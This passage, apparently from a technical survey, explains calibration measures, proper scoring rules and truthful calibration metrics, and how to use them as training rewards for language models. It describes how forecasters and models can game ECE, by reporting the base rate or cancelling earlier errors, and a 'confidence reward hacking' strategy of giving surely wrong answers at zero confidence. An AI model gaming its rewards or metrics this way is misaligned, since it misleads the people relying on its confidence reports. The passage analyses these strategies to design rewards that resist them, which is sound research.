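Binning removes most of this problem. If an evaluator pools neighbouring reports, the chance errors within each bin begin to average out, and the honest forecaster's ECE falls towards zero as the number of questions grows. Hartline and colleagues suggest letting the number of bins grow with the cube root of the number of questions, which gives ten bins for 1,000 questions. In the example with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, the honest forecaster then has an expected ECE of about 0.025, while a forecaster who always reports 0.5 has about 0.013. The constant forecaster scores better because all its reports fall into one large bin, where more of the chance errors cancel, while the honest reports are spread over four of the ten bins, each with its own chance error.

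Hartline and colleagues prove that this advantage is general. For any set of reports and outcomes, replacing every report with the average report never raises the binned or unbinned ECE. After the replacement there is only one bin, and the ECE is the size of the gap between the average report and the base rate. This gap equals the weighted average of the original gaps with their signs kept, so bins whose reports were too high offset bins whose reports were too low. The original ECE averages the sizes of the gaps without their signs, so it cannot be smaller, and it is strictly larger if at least one bin was too high and another too low.

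The theorem holds for every possible set of outcomes, so a forecaster can report the average of its honest credences on every question and be certain that its ECE will be no worse than if it had reported the credences themselves. The same is true of several other calibration measures designed to avoid the arbitrary choice of bins.

### Cancelling earlier errors

A forecaster that learns some outcomes before making later reports can also use those reports to repair its record. Suppose it has reported 0.5 on 100 questions, and 60 turned out true. It may have been honest and seen a few more successes than expected. It then faces 20 questions whose answer is certainly no. If it reports 0.5 on these instead of 0, 60 of the 120 questions it gave 0.5 will have turned out true, and its calibration error on them will fall from 0.1 to zero.

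If the forecaster honestly reports 0 on these 20 questions, they form a bin with no error, and the old gap of 0.1 now applies to 100 of 120 reports, so the ECE is about 0.083. If it reports 0.5 instead, it has 120 reports of 0.5 and 60 successes, so the ECE is 0. The Brier loss, however, rises from 0.208 with the honest reports to 0.25 with the false ones. Under the Brier score, later reports cannot change the loss on the first 100 questions.

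*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) constructs a sequence in which this trick always works. The questions come in blocks of three. The first is a fair coin flip, the second is certainly false, and the third is certainly true. An honest forecaster reports 0.5, 0 and 1. After 300 questions, the 100 coin flips usually won't have split exactly 50-50, which leaves an expected ECE of about 0.013. A strategic forecaster also reports 0.5 on the coin flip. If the coin lands heads, it reports 0.5 on the question that is certainly false, and if it lands tails, it reports 0.5 on the one that is certainly true. Each block then has two reports of 0.5, one on a true claim and one on a false claim, so the strategic forecaster's ECE is exactly 0.

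A forecaster can use a similar trick even when no outcome is certain. For a smoothed relative of ECE, Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a forecaster can gain by misreporting on any sequence of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. An honest forecaster's total error grows roughly as the square root of the number of events, while a suitable misreporting strategy keeps it within a power of the logarithm of that number. Later calibration measures reduce or remove the reward for misreporting, but *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) shows that no useful one removes it completely when outcomes arrive one at a time.

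### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster that always reports the base rate has to know the base rate. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster without that knowledge can still bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies, whatever sequence of events occurs, if it can choose its reports partly at random.

The randomness is essential. Suppose an opponent controls the weather and knows the forecaster's method. If the method isn't random, the opponent can predict each forecast, then make it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keep it dry otherwise. The gap between the average forecast and the frequency of rain is then at least 0.5 in each bin.

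A forecaster that randomises can beat this opponent, who has to settle the weather before seeing which number comes up. In one simple procedure, the forecaster reports only 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and keeps a running total of the errors at each. Rain can't have been less frequent than forecast when the report was 0, or more frequent than forecast when it was 1. If some report has no accumulated error, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring reports, say 0.40 and 0.41, where rain has been more frequent than forecast at the lower and less frequent than forecast at the higher. The forecaster picks between these two at random. If it rains, reporting 0.41 shrinks the accumulated error at 0.41, while reporting 0.40 increases the error at 0.40. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. The forecaster can set the odds so that the two effects nearly cancel on average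 in either case, and the errors stay small relative to the number of forecasts.

This procedure uses only the forecaster's past record. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration alone cannot distinguish real expertise from an uninformative procedure. A meteorologist who used such a method to guarantee calibration would have to ignore whatever she knew about tomorrow's weather. Foster and Hart therefore recommend testing experts by the Brier score. No procedure can drive the Brier loss to zero on every sequence, and if rain falls independently with a probability of one half each day, no forecaster can expect a loss below 0.25. When the weather has a pattern, such as rain that usually lasts exactly two days, a forecaster who spots it can sort the days better and get a lower loss.

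### Language models trained or selected on ECE

Suppose a developer rewards a language model for low ECE over large batches of answers, and the model gets 60% of them right. If it writes "60%" after every answer, its ECE is close to zero. Training would reinforce this at least as strongly as more informative calibrated reports, and usually more strongly on a finite batch.

Choosing between finished models by ECE carries a similar risk, because ECE can improve when the confidence reports do not. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that ECE may fall simply because a model becomes more accurate. A model that claims certainty on every question has an ECE equal to its error rate, so it looks well calibrated on easy tests. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that compares each sampled response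 with others to the same prompt, using a reward that depended only on whether the answer was right. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the trained model answered 88% correctly and its verbalised confidence had an ECE of 0.105. On the harder AIME 2025 competition, it answered 28% correctly and its ECE was 0.593. Its confidence reports on MATH-500 were no better than chance at identifying mistakes, even though the ECE there might pass for decent calibration. If one picked a right and a wrong answer at random from that set, the right one had the higher confidence slightly less than half the time (an AUROC of 0.475, with ties counting as half).

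To improve on this, Ma and colleagues add a separate reward for confidence, based on the calibration gap. The model answers each training question eight times and states a confidence after each answer. The reward is minus the absolute gap between that confidence and a target. The target is a weighted mix of the share of the eight answers that were right and the score for that answer, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.

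If the target were only the share of a question's eight responses that were right, all eight would have the same target. The reward would then not encourage the model to state more confidence in its right answers to that question than in its wrong ones. It could still encourage higher confidence on easy questions than on hard ones, which a target averaged over the whole training set would not.

The absolute gap causes a different problem. Its expected value is smallest when the report is the median of the target, whereas the expected squared gap is smallest at the mean. Suppose the model cannot tell two kinds of question apart. It gets all eight answers right on one kind, which makes up 60% of the questions, and all eight wrong on the other. Its answers are right 60% of the time, but the median target is 1, so it maximises its expected reward by claiming certainty. A mixed target does not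 remove the distortion. Suppose each answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, the share of right answers is close to 0.7, and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then about 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one, so the best report is about 0.85 under the absolute gap and 0.7 under the squared gap.

Ma and colleagues support their method with a theorem that the best confidence equals the expected accuracy. The theorem assumes a strictly proper score, so it does not cover the absolute gap they use. Even so, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, their method gave an ECE of 0.128 for verbalised confidence, against 0.372 for the model rewarded only for right answers, and its accuracy was slightly higher. An improper reward can evidently correct gross overconfidence, even if the honest report does not earn the highest reward.

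Their comparison of variants also shows that ECE and discrimination can rank models differently. One variant used only the share of right answers as its target, and another used only the correctness of each answer. On AIME 2025, the first had an ECE of 0.433 and the second 0.141, so a developer who selected on ECE would choose the second. Yet the first was better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.836 against 0.723. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so neither difference is precise. A Brier loss would have counted both miscalibration and poor discrimination in a single number.

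### Calibration as a diagnostic

Calibration is still worth measuring, because a proper score is hard to interpret alone. A Brier loss of 0.25 may come from an ideal forecaster predicting coin flips or an ignorant one predicting easy questions. An ECE of 0.3 means that the reports are off by 30 percentage points on average, and the best possible value is known to be 0. The flaws described above can't explain an ECE that large when an evaluator has plenty of questions and sensible bins. In the example with 1,000 questions and ten bins, chance errors add only about 0.025 to the honest forecaster's ECE. A high ECE is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, although a low ECE is only weak evidence that the forecaster knows anything.

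We also have reason to expect an honest forecaster to be calibrated. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian, someone whose probabilities are consistent with one another and who updates them on the evidence, expects to be well calibrated. If such a person gives many events a probability of 30% and half of them happen, that record is surprising given the person's own probabilities.

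Miscalibration is also the easiest part of the loss for a developer to fix. If it rained on 40% of the days with a forecast of 70%, the developer can relabel those forecasts as 40%. The days stay grouped as before, and the Brier loss falls by exactly the miscalibration term. Foster and Hart show that this also works without hindsight, through a method they call "calibeating". A forecaster can replace each new forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast, and in the long run the Brier loss falls by at least as much, even if an opponent chooses the weather. For the model that reports 0.9 on its right answers and 0.8 on its wrong ones, relabelling the two numbers as 1 and 0 cuts the Brier loss from 0.20 to 0. Relabelling does not help the model that always reports 0.7, whose loss stays at 0.21 until its reports distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

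## Calibration measures designed to be truthful

A forecaster can sometimes get a lower ECE by withholding information. Since 2024, researchers have looked for a measure that, like ECE, measures only calibration but gives honest reports the lowest expected error. Such a measure exists when the forecaster answers a batch of questions before learning any outcome, but it gives only a weak incentive to report anything more informative than the base rate. When outcomes arrive between reports, a measure can meet this requirement only approximately.

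### Three requirements

Haghtalab and colleagues asked three things of a calibration measure, and Hartline and colleagues later tightened the definitions. A measure is

- truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error, whatever those probabilities are;
- complete if the expected error of a calibrated forecaster falls to zero as the number of questions grows;
- sound if the expected error of a miscalibrated forecaster does not.

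A measure can easily have any two of these properties. One that gives every forecaster an error of 0 is truthful and complete but not sound. Binned ECE is complete and sound if the number of bins grows slowly with the number of questions, but it is not truthful. The Brier loss is truthful and sound but not complete. A forecaster who reports 0.5 on every flip of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, yet has a Brier loss of 0.25 however many flips there are, because the loss includes the uncertainty in the coin.

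Achieving all three together looks harder. Suppose a series of claims alternates between false and true. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 is calibrated, as is one who reports 0, 1, 0, 1. But one who reports 0.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.75, halfway between the two, is badly miscalibrated, since none of the claims at 0.25 are true. A calibration measure must therefore rise and then fall as the reports move from 0.5 towards the outcomes, while the Brier loss falls throughout. Hartline and colleagues show that this conflict does not rule out a truthful measure when the outcomes are independent of one another.

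### Scoring a random half of the questions

Haghtalab and colleagues proposed the first partial fix, which targets forecasters who use later reports to cancel earlier errors. They start from the smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE that doesn't use bins. It multiplies each gap between outcome and report by a weight between −1 and 1 that can change only gradually with the report, then adds the results, using the weights that make the total largest. Their subsampled version averages this error over all possible random subsets of the questions, where each question has a probability of one half of being included.

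In the earlier example with blocks of three questions, a strategic forecaster reports 0.5 on a coin flip and then on a claim whose answer it knows, so that the two gaps of 0.5 cancel. Under random selection, only one of the two reports counts half the time, which leaves a gap of 0.5 in one direction or the other. The honest forecaster's coin flip also counts half the time, and when it counts, it leaves a gap of 0.5 in a random direction. Both forecasters therefore have the same distribution of errors, with an expected total error of about 2.8 over 100 blocks, so the strategic forecaster gains nothing from its false reports.

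In other cases misreporting can still help, but Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the honest forecaster's expected error is never more than a constant multiple of the lowest achievable one, however many questions there are and even if the outcomes depend on one another. Because of the random selection, every forecaster's error grows at least roughly as fast as the square root of the total variance of the outcomes, and the honest forecaster's error grows no faster. This guarantee does not rule out the base-rate dodge, though, and Hartline and colleagues classify the measure as only approximately truthful.

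### Measures based on decisions

Calibration matters largely because people act on forecasts. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, proposed measuring calibration by how well forecasts serve people whose aims the forecaster doesn't know. For any proper score, the forecaster's regret is its total loss minus the total loss it would have had by reporting the base rate every time. The U-calibration error is the largest regret under any proper score with values between −1 and 1. If this error is small, nobody who took the forecasts at face value would have done much better by acting on the base rate alone. Checking only scores built from a bet at a single threshold gives the error to within a factor of two.

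Each of these scores is proper, but their maximum is not truthful, because which score is worst depends on the outcomes. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) shows that taking the maximum rewards exaggerated uncertainty. In its example, half the claims have a probability of 0.2 and half have a probability of 0.8. Suppose there are 500 of each, and 110 of the unlikely claims turn out true instead of the expected 100, which is ordinary chance variation. Someone who accepts a bet only when the forecast exceeds a threshold just above 0.2 would have declined all 500 bets on the unlikely claims after an honest forecast, although accepting them would have gained about 10. Given only the base rate of 0.5, the same person would have accepted them.

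If the forecaster reports 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the same person accepts the bets and has no regret. Someone with a threshold just above 0.4 declines, and would regret it only if more than 200 of the 500 claims turned out true, about 11 standard deviations above the expected number. The U-calibration error is then almost certainly zero, even though the reports are off by 0.2 and the Brier loss rises from 0.16 to 0.20. Taking a random half of the questions doesn't help, because this misreporting doesn't rely on errors cancelling out. The example also shows that U-calibration is not sound in the strict sense above, since the U-calibration error of these miscalibrated reports vanishes.

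Qiao and Zhao fix this with step calibration error. For each cut-off, they add up outcome minus report over all reports at or below it. The error is the largest of these totals in absolute value. In the example with 1,000 claims, the honest forecaster has an expected error of about 12, while the one who reports 0.4 and 0.6 has an error of about 100. With random selection added, the measure is truthful up to a constant factor for independent outcomes, and it still limits every decision-maker's regret.

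Qiao and Zhao prove, though, that if later probabilities can depend on earlier outcomes, no complete measure can both limit everyone's regret and be even roughly truthful. Their counterexample uses probabilities very close to 0.5. Whenever an event happens, all later probabilities are slightly higher than that event's, and whenever one doesn't, they are slightly lower. Some threshold therefore lies above the probability of every event that happened and below that of every event that didn't. A person who bets at this threshold and follows honest forecasts gets every bet wrong, while a forecaster who rounds everything to 0.5 causes little regret. The conflict largely disappears if random noise prevents the probabilities from being tuned this finely.

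### The averaged two-bin error

Hartline and colleagues found the first calibration measure that is exactly truthful, complete and sound. It applies to a batch of T questions with independent outcomes, where the forecaster makes every report before learning any outcome. An evaluator computes it as follows:

1. Pick a cut point c at random between 0 and 1. Put all reports below c in one bin and the rest in the other.
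2. In each bin, add up the gaps q − y, keeping their signs, and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by T².
4. Average the result over all possible cut points. Sorting the reports makes it possible to do this exactly.

The previous section used two questions with true probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 to show that ECE favours reporting 0.5 for both. Under the averaged two-bin error, a forecaster who does this and one who reports the true probabilities get different errors for each pair of outcomes, but the same error on average.

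| Outcomes | Chance | Two-bin error of reporting 0.25 and 0.75 | Two-bin error of reporting 0.5 twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First false, second true | 9/16 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Both false | 3/16 | 0.203 | 0.25 |
| Both true | 3/16 | 0.203 | 0.25 |
| First true, second false | 1/16 | 0.141 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 0.094 | 0.094 |

To see why honesty can't lose, take any division of the questions into bins. The expected square of a bin's total gap has two parts. One is the square of the sum of q − p over the bin, which is zero for honest reports. The other is the variance of the number of true claims in the bin. When outcomes are independent, variances add, so this second part is the sum of p(1 − p) over the questions in the bin. Adding up the bins gives the sum over all T questions, however the reports divide them. Therefore

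expected error = misreporting term + (1/T²) × Σ p(1 − p),

where the misreporting term is never negative, and the other term is the same for every forecaster.

Ordinary binned errors lack this property because they adjust for the size of each bin. If an evaluator squares the average gap in each bin and weights it by the bin's share of the questions, each occupied bin adds about the same amount of chance error, whatever its size. A forecaster who merges ten bins of reports into one then removes about nine tenths of the chance error. The two-bin error leaves out this adjustment, so a forecaster gains nothing by merging bins. Another fix is to put the same number of reports in every bin, which makes the adjustment identical across bins. Hartline and colleagues show that a squared version of ECE with such bins is also truthful.

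Reporting 0.5 twice produces the tie in the table because one report is 0.25 too high, the other is 0.25 too low, and the errors cancel exactly. A forecaster can rely on this cancellation only if it knows all the probabilities in the batch. Hartline and colleagues prove that if the forecaster must choose a reporting rule before the questions are drawn at random, honest reporting is the only rule that minimizes expected error.

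### How strong the incentive is

Despite that proof, the advantage of honesty can be small. The following calculation uses the formula above but is not in Hartline and colleagues' paper. Suppose the true probabilities p are independent draws from a distribution with mean m and variance v, and a forecaster reports m on all T questions. The reports then share one bin, so the misreporting term is the square of the sum of m − p, divided by T². The T gaps are independent, with mean zero and variance v, so the expected square of their sum is Tv. Honest reports therefore have an expected advantage of v/T over the constant report. Under the Brier loss, their expected advantage is the mean of (m − p)², which is v.

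For probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, the variance v is 1/108. With 1,000 questions, honest reporting lowers the expected Brier loss by about 0.009 and the expected two-bin error by about 0.000009.

A longer test doesn't make the difference easier to see. The constant forecaster's two-bin error varies between batches of 1,000 questions with a standard deviation of about 0.00035, nearly 40 times the advantage of honesty, and both are inversely proportional to the number of questions. Multiplying the measure by T would restore the incentive but make it incomplete. For calibrated forecasters, the expected two-bin error is the expected Brier loss divided by T, so the multiplied measure would again give them a loss of about 0.25 on coin flips.

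Every complete measure has this weakness. The honest forecaster and the one who always reports the base rate are both calibrated, so completeness drives their errors, and the difference between them, to zero. The two-bin error is much better at detecting miscalibration. A forecaster who always reports 0.6 when the base rate is 0.5 has an error of about 0.01 regardless of the number of questions. Reporting 0.4 and 0.6 when the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8 adds 0.004 to the error.

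### When the forecaster also chooses the answer

A language model that answers a question and then states its confidence can also lower its measured error by choosing a different answer. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a truthful measure stops being truthful when the forecaster also chooses which answer to report a probability for. Suppose a question has ten options, and the model gives one a probability of 0.5 and another 0.2. If it picks the likelier option and reports 0.5, chance contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the expected squared error. If it picks the other and reports 0.2, chance contributes only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The model therefore gets a lower expected error by picking the worse answer, even though its confidence is accurate in both cases.

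The correction adds a small penalty for wrong answers, equal to the share of wrong answers divided by the number of questions. The losses for the two choices are now 0.75 and 0.96 on the same scale, so the model does best by picking the more likely option and reporting its true probability. The penalty vanishes as the number of questions grows, which keeps the measure complete.

Truthful measures may also give more stable rankings. Lu and colleagues compared versions of an image classifier trained on different amounts and selections of data. Under the usual calibration error for top-answer confidence, the overall trend reversed when the number of bins changed from 5 to 2,000, but it stayed the same under the truthful forms of that error.

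### When outcomes arrive one at a time

A forecaster who learns outcomes along the way can respond to them, so the argument from adding variances no longer applies. In August 2026, Gokul and colleagues proved that no measure for this setting can be exactly truthful, complete and sound at once, even if the outcomes are independent.

In their simplest example, the measure ignores the order of the questions. The first half are fair coin flips, and the second half are claims that are certainly true. On rare occasions, every coin flip comes up false. None of an honest forecaster's claims at 0.5 are then true, so the record looks badly miscalibrated. If the forecaster instead keeps reporting 0.5 in the second half, exactly half of all the claims at 0.5 are true, and the record looks perfect. With enough questions, a complete and sound measure must give the second record a lower error. A forecaster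 who misreports only on this occasion, and is honest otherwise, therefore has a lower expected error than one who is always honest.

The general proof also covers measures that take order into account. It starts with a calibrated record and replaces its entries one at a time with those of a miscalibrated record. Since the miscalibrated record has a higher error, at least one replacement must raise the error. Gokul and colleagues then construct a series of questions in which a forecaster must make that replacement to report honestly but can avoid it with a single false report.

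The unavoidable gain from misreporting can be tiny. With ten coin flips, the chance that all come up false is 1 in 1,024, and it halves with each further flip. Gokul and colleagues prove that, for any complete and sound measure, the gain cannot shrink faster than exponentially as the number of questions, T, grows, and they offer a measure that comes close to this limit. It subtracts a threshold of T^(−α) from the smooth calibration error per question and sets negative results to zero. An honest forecaster's chance errors then rarely count, so the forecaster rarely has any to offset by misreporting. The measure also adds the Brier loss multiplied by T^(−α), so every forecaster has some error whenever the outcomes are uncertain. For any α between 0 and 1/2, the measure remains complete and sound, and the honest forecaster's expected error exceeds the lowest achievable one by a percentage that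 shrinks almost exponentially in a power of T.

A smaller α makes the measure closer to truthful but raises the threshold. With α = 1/4 and 10,000 questions, the measure excludes smooth calibration errors below 0.1 and adds a tenth of the Brier loss. Honest forecasters and those who always report the base rate will usually both have errors below the threshold, so only the Brier term separates their scores.

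## Proper scores as training rewards for language models

Developers can use a truthful calibration measure to grade a finished record of reports. They can also use a proper score earlier, as a reward during training. In one sense they have always done so, because the pretraining loss for language models is a log score on text.

### Pretraining

At each position in the pretraining text, a language model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the next token. This is the log score with the sign reversed and thousands of possible outcomes instead of two. The losses along a passage add up to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the whole passage, so the score also applies to sentences and documents.

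Because the log score is proper, the model minimizes its expected loss by giving each continuation a probability equal to how often it follows in the training text. Suppose 60 of every 100 passages containing "the capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 40 with "Sydney". The best probabilities are then 0.6 and 0.4, even if the model could infer with certainty from other passages that the capital is Canberra. Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities of which words come next, and these match the probabilities of what is true only as far as the text is accurate. When the model writes out its confidence in an answer, pretraining likewise rewards it for predicting the number a writer would put there, whether or not that number matches the answer's chance of being right.

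Even so, pretraining can produce calibrated answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) examined when this happens in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They had a model answer the same question many times and used a second model to reduce each answer to a short standard form, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They defined the model's confidence as the share of its answers that matched the most common one.

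Their explanation starts from a model whose confidence, measured this way, is miscalibrated. Suppose its most common answer is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The model could then lower its loss by taking a little probability away from every wording of an answer whenever it is 70% likely to give that answer. Pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. But the model writes one token at a time, so it can make this change only if it can predict, before the first word, how likely it is to reach each answer. It usually can when the answer is short, but when it reasons at length first, the answer depends on reasoning it has not yet written.

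The theory therefore predicts that base models, which have had only pretraining, will be calibrated when they answer directly. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. Models further trained to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated with any style of answer. The explanation remains partly a conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove that this kind of calibration is equivalent to having no such simple improvement left, but they support the other steps with weaker theorems. They also have to assume that the model has no easy improvement left on the test questions in particular, which is plausible if the pretraining text contains many similar questions.

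Other researchers have found the same loss of calibration after pretraining. According to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), the evidence consistently shows that base models are better calibrated than their instruction-tuned counterparts, though earlier work on calibration over meanings covered only short, single-step answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds the same gap when researchers explicitly ask models for their confidence. The gap persists with or without the formatting that marks a text as a chat, so the formatting does not explain it.

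A calibrated base model can still write falsehoods. If the training text never gives a certain person's birthday, the model can do no better than spread its probability over all 365 dates. If it then states one of them as fact, it will almost always be wrong, even though its probabilities were accurate. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen only once indicates how many the model has never seen.

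### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

After pretraining, developers often train models further and choose between versions based on the share of questions answered correctly. A right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever a model has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

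The classic remedy is to penalise errors. In the threshold quiz described earlier, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive exactly when p is above t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. Giving a credit of t for abstaining and 0 for an error creates the same incentive.

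Kalai and colleagues add that the question should include the penalty for a wrong answer, because the right threshold depends on the use. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong guess about how many people an elevator can carry. Including the penalty also lets a tester check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

They tried this with four leading models and a simple check to reduce errors. The model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives average scores on SimpleQA with and without this check. In the first two columns, the question includes nothing about scoring and errors carry no penalty. In the last two, the question includes a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1.

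| Model | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, with check | Penalised score, direct answer | Penalised score, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who selects on accuracy would reject the check for all four models, while one who selects on the penalised score would adopt it. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero when they answered directly. Abstaining on every question would have scored higher, so the models were overconfident about which questions they could answer.

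With a single threshold t, abstaining shows only that p is probably below t, so a user who needs a different threshold has to ask again. A stated probability would serve users with any threshold, but right-or-wrong grading gives the model no incentive to state an accurate one. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 whether the model reports 0.5 or 0.99.

### When the model chooses both the answer and the confidence

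A language model chooses its answer as well as its confidence, so it also affects how likely it is to be right. This complicates the obvious fix, which is to ask for a confidence with each answer and reward the model with its Brier score.

If a model gives an answer with probability p of being right and honestly reports p, its expected Brier score is −p(1 − p). This is zero, the best possible score, both when the answer is certainly right and when it is certainly wrong. If the best answer the model can find has a 0.6 probability of being right, honestly reporting 0.6 gives an expected score of −0.24, while giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting 0 guarantees a score of 0. The model can do this on almost any question, because wrong answers are easy to find and "Unknown" usually counts as one. The literature calls this deliberate wrong answering "confidence reward hacking". The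 log score has the same flaw.

The model's report remains truthful throughout, because 0 is the correct confidence for an answer that is certainly wrong. The proper score elicits truthful confidence reports, as intended, but it doesn't reward the model for trying to answer correctly.

A bonus of 1 for a right answer changes the expected reward to

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the likeliest answer earns the most. The size of the bonus relative to the Brier score matters, though. If a developer counts the Brier score twice to put more emphasis on calibration, the expected reward becomes

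p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1),

which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. On those questions a surely wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns more. With a bonus of 1 and the log score, the same happens below about 0.65. The table shows the expected reward for an honest confidence.

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier alone | 1 if right, plus Brier | 1 if right, plus twice Brier | 1 if right, plus log |
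|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe in general. Let f(q) be the total reward, including any bonus, for a right answer given with confidence q, and let g(q) be the total for a wrong one. They call a reward "non-hackable" if it has three properties: f rises with q and g falls, the honest report earns the highest expected reward, and the expected reward for an honest report rises with the chance of being right.

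The third property comes down to a simple comparison. An honest model with probability p of being right expects

V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p).

When an answer's probability p of being right rises slightly, the honest report rises with it. This change in the report hardly affects the expected reward, because the honest report already maximizes it. The expected reward therefore changes at the rate f(p) − g(p), where f and g are the rewards for right and wrong answers at a given stated confidence. Answers that are more likely to be right have a higher expected reward as long as f is greater than g. Since f rises and g falls as confidence increases, f − g is smallest at confidence 0, so it is enough to check that a right answer with a confidence near 0 gets at least as much reward as a wrong answer with the same confidence.

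The theorem that Tan and colleagues prove combines this check with the condition for a proper score. In terms of the weights w(q) on bets from the earlier section, a reward is non-hackable if and only if

- f′(q) = (1 − q)w(q) and g′(q) = −q w(q), for some weights w(q) that are never negative;
- f is at least as large as g as q approaches 0.

If the weights are positive everywhere, honest reports and better answers earn strictly more than dishonest reports and worse answers. If the weights are zero, the two may earn the same, as when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

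With a bonus of 1 and the Brier score, a right answer at a confidence of 0 earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong one, so the reward just passes. With twice the Brier score, the right answer earns −1 and the reward fails. With the log score, it earns minus infinity, so no bonus is large enough unless the developer keeps confidences away from 0. The bonus can also vary with confidence. Tan and colleagues designed a reward that gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Both are 0 when q is 0, so the reward passes, but the penalty for a wrong answer still grows without limit as q approaches 1.

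### Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards

Damani, Puri and colleagues introduced the reward with expected value p² in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They proved that it favours the answer most likely to be correct and an accurate confidence, and that any bounded proper score can replace the Brier score if the bonus is large enough. They called the training method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

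Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that had only been pretrained. The questions came from HotpotQA, where answering requires combining facts from two paragraphs of supporting text. To create real uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions and left only irrelevant ones in their place. They trained one copy of the model on 20,000 of these questions with a reward for right answers only, and another with RLCR. The RLCR copy wrote out its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and then its confidence as a number. The table also gives results on six other question sets that neither copy had trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

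| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The copy rewarded only for right answers has an ECE equal to its error rate, at 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other tasks. A model that claimed certainty on every question would show the same match. The copy's confidence reports were also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. So its ECE on HotpotQA fell after this training because it answered more questions correctly, not because its confidence reports improved.

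RLCR lowered the ECE to 0.03 but reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. Its confidence reports also helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, since a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, counting ties as half. On mathematics problems, a second pair of models had an ECE of 0.26 without the calibration reward and 0.10 with it, with almost the same accuracy.

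Most of this improvement evidently came from the reward, not from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the copy trained only on right answers to write the same analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR copy to skip the analysis, its ECE rose to 0.09.

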